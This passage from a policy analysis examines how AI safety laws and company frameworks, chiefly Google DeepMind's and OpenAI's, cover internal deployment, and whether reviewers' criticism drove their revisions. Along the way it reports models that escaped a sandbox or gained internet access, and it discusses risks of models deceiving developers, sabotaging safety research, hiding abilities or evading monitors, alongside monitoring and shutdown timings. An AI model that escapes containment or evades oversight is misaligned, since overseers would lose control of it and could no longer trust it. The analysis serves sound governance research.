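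Kwon and Casper tie each gap to particular clauses, so readers can check their argument against the legal texts. But they wrote when SB 53 had been in force for only a few weeks and the RAISE Act had not yet taken effect. Regulators and courts may settle some of the ambiguities. Leaving "extensively" undefined also has some merit. If the law set a limit of 500 users, a company could stay under it by giving a model to 20 researchers who each ran hundreds of copies, which might be more dangerous than wider access. Without a fixed limit, a regulator could still argue that this was extensive use.

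### What a company can leave out and still comply

A company that writes its framework to satisfy one of these laws can reproduce the law's gaps. The developer in the earlier example gives 2,000 engineers access to a model on 1 March, finds in July testing that the model has reached the cyberattack threshold, and releases it with safeguards on 1 September. Suppose SB 53 applies and the company has added this sentence to its framework: "Before using a frontier model extensively within the company, our safety team reviews the available risk assessments and the adequacy of our mitigations."

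The sentence addresses the subject that California requires. In February the safety team holds its review, finds that nobody has assessed the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, and approves the model for use. The company has done what it said it would do. It could have given itself even more leeway by defining "extensive" use as use without human supervision.

Suppose the company sends its summaries to the Office of Emergency Services at the end of each quarter. The office would first learn about a July test from the September summary, four weeks after the public could read about it in the transparency report. If the company had decided in August not to release the model, the public would not have learned about the test.

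A reviewer who compared this framework with SB 53 would have to mark the required statement as present. The main limit of a legal comparison is that one weak sentence can satisfy it. If the framework did not mention internal use, and the statement was not in a separate compliance document, the reviewer could point to a missing statement and a possible penalty, which is a firmer result than a low mark on a rubric. To judge whether the sentence would prevent any harm, the reviewer needs a threat scenario like Apollo's. Checking whether the safety team met in February requires access to the company's records.

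The requirements also cover some of the five coverage points better than others. SB 53 is strongest on scope, because a company cannot lawfully leave internal use out of its framework. Companies must also address safeguards and a review at the time of the decision, but the law sets no minimum for either. On decision authority, a company must describe its "internal governance practices", but it need not name anyone who can withdraw a model from staff use. Companies make their disclosures to the state, not to the public.

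The European Code leaves similar choices to the company. METR (2025) has written an example framework that marks which provisions of the Code each passage derives from. The framework includes trigger points for evaluations throughout development and deployment, and sections on record keeping and incident response. A developer that adopted this whole structure would still have to decide whether wider staff access should trigger a new test.

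### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

An early dispute over SB 53, California's AI safety law, showed how much can depend on a framework's wording. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model that the company treated as "high" risk for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, then alleged that OpenAI had broken its own framework and therefore the law. Nolan (2026) reported both sides' arguments for Fortune in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*.

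The Midas Project's complaint concerned a public release, but the safeguards it discussed are also relevant to internal deployment. OpenAI's framework requires protections for models with high cybersecurity risk, to prevent them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project said that the model had reached this risk level and that OpenAI did not appear to have put the protections in place before deploying it.

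OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework. It conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified it in the safety report published with the model. OpenAI reads the framework as requiring the extra protections only if a model combines high cybersecurity risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It said it had found no such ability in the model, based on its tests and the judgment of internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group. It acknowledged that it has no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relies on indirect tests.

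The critics disputed both parts of this defence. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, thought the framework was unambiguous. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI could not rule out long-range autonomy, since an earlier, weaker model already led benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. It added that if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release.

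The Midas Project's last point is the most persuasive. A company that interprets its own rule when the rule becomes inconvenient will usually find a reading that allows it to proceed, even if it acts in good faith. SB 53 partly addresses this problem by requiring a company that materially modifies its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. However, the company can argue that it has modified nothing and is only explaining what the old text always meant.

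Ambiguity in a framework also makes a penalty harder to obtain. SB 53 protects a company whose false statement was reasonable and made in good faith. It gives no such protection to a company that fails to follow its framework, but the Attorney General would first have to show what the framework required. If a court found OpenAI's reading plausible, it might find no violation. The Attorney General's office told Fortune that it could not confirm or deny any investigation.

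The Midas Project could make its complaint only because OpenAI had released the model and published its risk rating. If OpenAI had kept the model for its own engineers, the same ambiguous sentence could have governed its use, and no watchdog would have known there was anything to dispute. Outsiders do sometimes learn about internal decisions, as they did when OpenAI announced a pause in some internal work on an upcoming model, Astra. Fortune (2026) reported in August that the pause would last until OpenAI could add stronger security controls, and that OpenAI had imposed it because the model had reached a critical threshold for cyberattacks.

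### Who checks that companies comply

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) objects that California has "no systematic way to verify compliance". The advocacy group expects enforcement to depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. Whistleblowers are probably the most important of these for internal deployment. SB 53 requires large developers to provide an anonymous channel for reporting concerns and forbids retaliation, but these provisions cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who noticed a model evading its monitors would have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law. Kwon and Casper note that the RAISE Act has no whistleblower provisions.

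A year after SB 53 passed, the Carnegie Endowment returned to the law with *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a guide for the officials who have to implement it. The guide recommends that companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and that government bodies verify what the companies say. According to the guide, California still has to decide how detailed companies' frameworks should be. That decision will largely determine whether a sentence like the invented one above is enough.

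Singer and colleagues also recommend that California strengthen its capacity to evaluate models and ensure companies report enough information about serious incidents. They want the state to prepare for AI that fully automates AI research, which companies would use internally before it affected any customer. They see the law as a first step that should produce evidence for later policies. This is a reasonable defence of a modest law, but the evidence on internal use goes to California's Office of Emergency Services in confidential summaries, so researchers and other governments will benefit only if the state finds a way to share some of it. Several contributors have since changed jobs, including one who moved to Anthropic and another who moved to the Office of Emergency Services.

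Illinois is the first state to require an independent audit, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Under the bill that the Senate passed, a large developer must hire an auditor every year from 2028, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor would have access to all materials reasonably necessary, including unredacted documents, and would report whether the company had substantially complied with its duties, which include following its own framework. The auditor could therefore ask for the record of the February review in the example above.

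The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls, including whether it has appointed senior staff to implement them and given those staff enough power. This could show who is responsible for each safeguard, which Carlucci and colleagues could not determine from public documents. The company then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. However, auditing compliance does not strengthen a weak commitment. If the framework requires only that a team review the available assessments, the auditor can confirm that the team did so, but the Illinois law does not require the auditor to judge whether the company should have tested the model first.

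## Successive versions of the frameworks and what changed after criticism

Each review judges a framework as it stood on one date. Companies then revise their frameworks, often within a year, so readers can compare versions for signs that criticism made a difference. If a company adds a sentence on internal deployment a few months after reviewers asked for one, it may be responding to them, but it may also be responding to a new law, an accident or a competitor's framework.

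### Google DeepMind's revisions

Google DeepMind's first framework, from May 2024, had levels of safeguards that included limits on internal use, though only as illustrations. Version 2.0 of the *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) replaced these levels with a single procedure for any model that reached a threshold for misuse. Staff were to develop safeguards and write a safety case, which a governance body had to approve before "general availability deployment". A footnote defined this as public deployment for production use without significant restrictions, so the rule did not apply to employees' use of the same model. The company's *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) said that all critical capabilities deserved the more thorough procedure, but did not explain why the references to internal use had been removed.

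Seven months later, version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) extended the procedure to internal deployment. A model that reaches a threshold for AI research now needs an approved safety case before "large scale internal deployments" as well as before external deployment. Possible safeguards include monitoring, audits and limits on what the model can access. The company did not define "large scale" or name the body that gives approval.

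Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) replaced "large scale" with "high-risk" and defined high-risk internal deployment as use by Google employees for purposes that could enable severe threat scenarios, such as building internal security infrastructure or automating AI research. The rule can now apply to a team of 20 that uses a model to automate research, but probably not to thousands of employees who use it to draft emails. This distinction is sensible because a model's access and tasks affect the danger more than the number of users does.

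The same version introduces Tracked Capability Levels, which are lower thresholds for harm that is significant but not severe. One applies when a model has enough stealth and situational awareness that Google DeepMind cannot rule out that it could significantly undermine human control. In version 3.0, an almost identical description was only an illustration, and the company wrote that monitoring "may be applied" in high-stakes internal deployments. The company now promises to assess such a model periodically, taking high-risk internal use into account, and to add safeguards if the remaining risk is unacceptable, though it still decides what is acceptable.

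Timing remains the weakest point, because Google DeepMind still ties its promised assessment of a new model to the first external deployment. High-risk internal use needs approval only if the model has reached a threshold, and no rule requires the company to find out whether it has before staff start using it. The company may well know by then anyway, because it examines versions of a model throughout development.

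Version 3.1 also states that safeguards against misuse are necessary "only for external deployment, not internal deployment or further development". The company's reason is that background checks, access restrictions and similar controls are enough against misuse by insiders for now. Stating the reason at least lets critics dispute it, and Apollo's power scenario is the obvious objection, since an executive with legitimate access would pass a background check.

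In the earlier example, version 3.1 would not require extra safeguards for the 2,000 engineers' use merely because the model had reached the cyberattack threshold. Letting the model edit code and start training runs might count as high-risk use, but the approval rule would apply only if the model had also reached a threshold for AI research or stealth.

### OpenAI's two frameworks and its November announcement

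OpenAI addressed scope earlier, with the clause on significant internal agents in the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*. The framework also requires safeguards during development once a model reaches the "Critical" threshold, whatever the deployment plans. At the lower "High" threshold, it requires safeguards before deployment, but "deployment" may not cover staff using a model as an ordinary chatbot.

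OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to explain how it meets its legal obligations. Its coverage of internal deployment is narrower. The procedures apply to models that OpenAI has deployed externally "and in some cases internally", and the internal cases concern only the risk of a model circumventing oversight. SB 53 similarly singles out this risk when it requires companies to address internal use.

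OpenAI has kept the Preparedness Framework and says the two documents together describe its practices. But it names the newer one as its framework under California's SB 53, which penalises companies that fail to follow their frameworks. The Midas Project based its February 2026 complaint on the Preparedness Framework. If someone made a similar complaint about internal use now, OpenAI could reply that the Preparedness Framework's broader promise is not in the document the law enforces.

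The most important change for internal deployment came on 18 November 2026, when OpenAI's announcement *Managing frontier AI risk* set out separate safeguards for research, internal deployment and external deployment. OpenAI now requires a review before a model moves from research to staff use, and another before release. It keeps models in isolated environments during research. During internal deployment, it tests their alignment (whether they behave as intended) and monitors them closely.

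In the example of the 2,000 engineers, this rule would have required a decision before 1 March. It addresses both when the decision is made and who makes it, although its value depends on which tests the reviewers must see and whether they can refuse. Announcing the rule also does not amend either framework, and the state would find it harder to enforce until OpenAI writes it into the text it has designated under California law.

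### Anthropic, Meta and xAI

Individual sentences are harder to trace at the other companies. Anthropic has a separate compliance framework for California's law, so a promise on internal use that disappears from its main policy may have moved there. A reviewer has to check both documents before concluding that it was deleted.

Anthropic has committed to publishing risk reports and to seeking external review of them under certain conditions, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) notes in *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. This change may improve disclosure. Google DeepMind has made no similar commitment. The researcher tentatively welcomes Google DeepMind's decision to keep a single framework, which also makes its revisions easier to follow.

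Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute credited Meta's newer framework with more detail on identifying risks and with provisions on loss of control. The earlier framework was strongest on who inside Meta may use a dangerous model, and neither change addresses that. xAI's draft promised safeguards before "broad internal or external deployment", but METR's latest excerpts don't include that promise. xAI may have kept it, but the reviewers found no procedure connecting a breach of its thresholds to a decision about deployment.

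### The changes in wording

The table covers Google DeepMind and OpenAI, whose revisions are the easiest to compare sentence by sentence. "Weaker" marks a change that reduced coverage of internal deployment.

| Company and date | Earlier wording | Later wording | Coverage point | Preceding criticism | Company's stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | "highly restricted and monitored internal use", as an illustration | Approval before "general availability deployment" | Safeguards (weaker) | METR in January 2025, asking for more attention to internal use | All critical capabilities deserve the fuller procedure |
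| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Approval before "general availability deployment" | Approval also before "large scale internal deployments", at AI research thresholds | Scope, decision authority | METR, Stix and colleagues, Collman and colleagues | Such deployments "can also pose risk" |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | "Can or has been used to accelerate AI development" | "Has been used to accelerate AI development" | Timing (weaker) | None aimed at this wording | Sharper threshold definitions |
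| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | "large scale internal deployments" | "high-risk internal deployments" | Scope | Kwon and Casper, on a similar term in state laws | None in its list of changes |
| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | Monitoring "may be applied" | Extra safeguards "will be applied" if the risk is unacceptable | Safeguards | Stelling and colleagues, on tentative misalignment thresholds | To identify less extreme risks sooner |
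| OpenAI, May 2026 | "significant agents deployed only internally" | "in some cases internally", in a second document | Scope (weaker in that document) | The Midas Project, on unclear wording about a release | To meet legal requirements |
| OpenAI, November 2026 | Safeguards during development at the "Critical" threshold | Review before a model moves from research to staff use | Timing, decision authority | Future of Life Institute, July 2026 | In August 2026, the growing risk of developing and testing models internally |

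### Four tests of influence

The table shows what came before each change, which is not enough to show what caused it. Four tests help.

- Order in time. The criticism has to come first, early enough for the company to draft and approve new wording. Apollo's report of April 2025 cannot have prompted OpenAI's clause on internal agents, because the report cites that clause.
- Match in substance. The new text has to do what the critics asked, and a new heading on the same subject is not enough. Google DeepMind scored poorly for governance in SaferAI's study, and version 3.1 has a new governance section. But as the GovAI researcher points out, it does not state who can block a deployment.
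- Acknowledgement. The company has to credit a reviewer or a particular criticism for the change. General thanks are weak evidence. In version 2.0, Google DeepMind thanked Apollo Research, METR and GovAI for their input, yet that was the version that dropped the internal safeguards.
- Rival causes. New laws, more capable models, incidents and competitors' frameworks can each produce the same sentence. The case for influence is stronger if the new text contains something that critics asked for and these other causes do not explain.

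If a framework change came before the criticism or doesn't match what the critics asked for, there is no reason to credit them with it. If it came afterward and matches, but the company hasn't acknowledged their influence, the critics may have influenced it, but this is unproven.

### A strong case: Google DeepMind extends its reviews to staff use

The September 2025 rule on large-scale internal deployments is the change most likely to have been caused by criticism. METR had made the general argument in January. Apollo's report and the critique by Collman and colleagues followed in April, which left five months for revision.

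Collman and colleagues had objected to Google DeepMind's treatment of automated AI research as a misuse risk, and version 2.0 of its framework did list it alongside weapons and cyberattacks. Version 3.0 made changes that closely match their objection, giving automated AI research its own section and adding the danger that models capable of it may undermine human control.

Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) explained the change on Google DeepMind's behalf in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*. They wrote that models at these levels pose misalignment risks as well as misuse risks, partly because developers are likely to build them into their own work, which is nearly the same point the critics made. The new rule also resembles, more loosely, Apollo's proposal that a company should test a model and get approval before staff use it. The resemblance is looser because Google DeepMind promised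 approval only by "the appropriate governance function", not by the kind of board Apollo wanted.

The acknowledgements are weaker evidence that reviewers influenced the rule. Flynn and colleagues credit lessons from earlier versions, evolving best practice, and collaboration with experts in industry, academia and government, but they name no reviewer. A footnote to version 3.0 links to METR's work on safety frameworks and to Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks. The footnote shows that the company consulted all three, but not which of them influenced the rule.

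There are several plausible rival causes.

- The company's own plans. In February 2025, before the April critiques, Google DeepMind listed a "broader approach" to AI research risks as future work. It also expected to require safety cases for models that might deceive their developers.
- Law. Europe's duties for the most capable models took effect in August 2025, and version 3.0 uses the vocabulary of those rules, including "systemic risk". Governor Newsom signed SB 53 a week after its publication.
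- A competitor. OpenAI's framework had covered some internal agents since April, and the footnote links to OpenAI's announcement of that framework.

Law and competition could explain why the company wrote something about internal deployment, but neither required it to stop treating automated research only as a misuse risk. The company's earlier plans explain that change better, since version 2.0 had already warned that these capabilities could worsen other risks in the longer term. The critics may have sped up or sharpened work already under way, but without an acknowledgement or dated drafts, their influence is unproven.

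### A weak case: OpenAI's review before staff use

OpenAI's November 2026 rule matches outside advice even more closely. In July, the Future of Life Institute's reviewers had told the company to evaluate the risks of internal deployment before broad internal use, and Apollo and METR had made similar recommendations in 2025. The review OpenAI announced in November takes place at almost exactly that point. But the events of the intervening months explain the change at least as well as the advice does.

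On 20 July, OpenAI disclosed in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) that it had paused internal access to a model built for long, open-ended tasks. During limited staff use, the model had failed in new ways that existing tests had not caught. Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI restores limited access after safety failures*, reported that the company had by then restored some access. The episode supports the reviewers' concern about staff use, but it also shows the limits of their remedy, because testing before access would have missed these failures. OpenAI found them by monitoring a small deployment.

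In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, OpenAI attributed its new safeguards to a security incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and to preliminary evidence it had found that Astra might reach the "Critical" threshold for cyberattacks. The company had paused some training for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, linked the slowdown to an unreleased model that had escaped its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it.

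OpenAI admitted in the August statement that it had concentrated its monitoring on internal deployments and its most advanced training runs, and had not monitored every model run that used tools. It now requires monitoring whenever Astra uses tools, and estimates that this uses about 20 per cent as much computing power as the activity being monitored.

OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its system detects worrying activity. In the most serious cases, staff then have 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm before they are expected to stop the activity. Even if both targets are met, a dangerous run could continue for about an hour after detection.

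OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model had gained limited internet access. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published during the pause, argued that developers should need structured safety documentation to continue any frontier reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward). The company said it was working on a framework to codify these practices.

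The November rules therefore followed both the outside reviews and the September pause. The pause best explains the rules on containment. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, the company's strongest models continually test the barriers, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order. (The 35 seconds do not include the time people take to notice a problem and give the order.)

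The review before staff use fits the July failures, which happened during use by employees, better than the September incident, which happened during research. OpenAI had also promised in August to revise its Preparedness Framework to cover training and deployment together, so the reform had started before the September pause. The pause may have made it stricter or faster.

Growing capability is another possible cause of the changes, apart from criticism. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, OpenAI considered its original framework obsolete for systems that can hack autonomously. Governments were also asking for change. The UK AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, published on 12 October 2026, called for new practices because risks now emerge during development, though the institute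 did not seek to impose requirements.

OpenAI's August explanation does not mention any outside review of its framework. The reviewers may have made the change easier by giving staff a ready-made proposal, but the incidents explain the timing much better, and the reviewers' influence is again unproven.

### Promises that became weaker

Criticism has not reliably improved the frameworks, since their coverage of internal deployment has sometimes shrunk while reviewers were asking for more. Stelling and colleagues found commitments that companies had weakened without clear justification. Google DeepMind's version 3.0 contains the strongest example of progress, but one of its passages also became weaker.

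Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework changed a threshold for AI research. In version 2.0, a model reached the threshold if it "can or has been used" to accelerate AI development substantially, for example to twice its 2020 to 2024 pace. Version 3.0 keeps only "has been used" and drops the example. A company's own researchers are most likely to use a model this way. Read literally, version 3.0 requires Google DeepMind to approve large-scale internal deployment of a model at this threshold, but the model reaches the threshold only after someone has used it to speed up research substantially. Early-warning tests may alert the company sooner, and a second threshold, for fully automating a research team's work, still depends on what a model can do. Flynn and colleagues describe the new definitions only as sharper.

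The framework has also become vaguer about who makes decisions. Version 2.0 named three Google councils as examples of the bodies that would approve a response when a model reached an early-warning level. Version 3.1 names none, even though Google DeepMind lists a description of its governance structure among the improvements.

Not all of the revisions weakened the text. In version 2.0 of its framework, Google DeepMind reserved the right to make its adoption of the protocols depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones. That reservation would have made any promise about internal use less reliable, and version 3.0 dropped it.

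Promises to pause have attracted more attention. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found in July 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally as they approached danger limits. They criticised version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy in particular.

The weakening of these pledges affects internal deployment less than it might seem, because many of them, including Anthropic's, covered training and not the use of existing models. Google DeepMind's version 2.0 covered both, since a response plan "may involve putting deployment or further development on hold". Version 3.0 omits that sentence, which had never obliged the company to do anything. A weaker promise to pause training still affects internal deployment indirectly, because staff will probably use the next model before anyone else does.

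The reviewers counted OpenAI among the companies that had weakened their pledges, but within three months it had paused staff access to one model and interrupted training twice. A company can therefore be more cautious than its framework requires. However, OpenAI decided for itself when to stop and resume, which a framework is supposed to settle in advance.

### Replies to reviewers

Companies rarely reply directly to criticism, and the replies on record have little to do with internal deployment. OpenAI answered the Midas Project in detail, but about a public release. In Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, Mistral responded to the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 grades by arguing that the institute's AI Safety Index penalises companies that publish their model weights. It said that customers of such companies can add their own safeguards and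 that outsiders can examine the models. This is a reasonable point about released models, but it does not apply to a model that only Mistral's staff can use.

Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that the institute's survey was already influencing "internal discussions" at companies. He cited rising participation as evidence, with five of the nine companies answering the latest survey. But a company can take the survey seriously enough to spend time answering it without rewriting its framework as a result, and Tegmark has an interest in the survey's success.

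The clearest acknowledgement of an outside organisation is in the *Frontier Governance Framework*, where OpenAI writes that its approach draws on METR's original proposal for responsible scaling policies. METR's 2023 example had already covered internal users, but OpenAI credits METR only with the general idea and attributes the document itself to new legal requirements.

GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published in September 2026, reports that chief executives of frontier companies have committed to hosting independent evaluators with access similar to an employee's. The researchers recommend that the evaluators examine how a company monitors its internal agents, what it permits them to do and how well aligned its models are, and that they publish detailed reports at least quarterly. With that access, an evaluator could check whether OpenAI holds its new review before employees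 start using a model.
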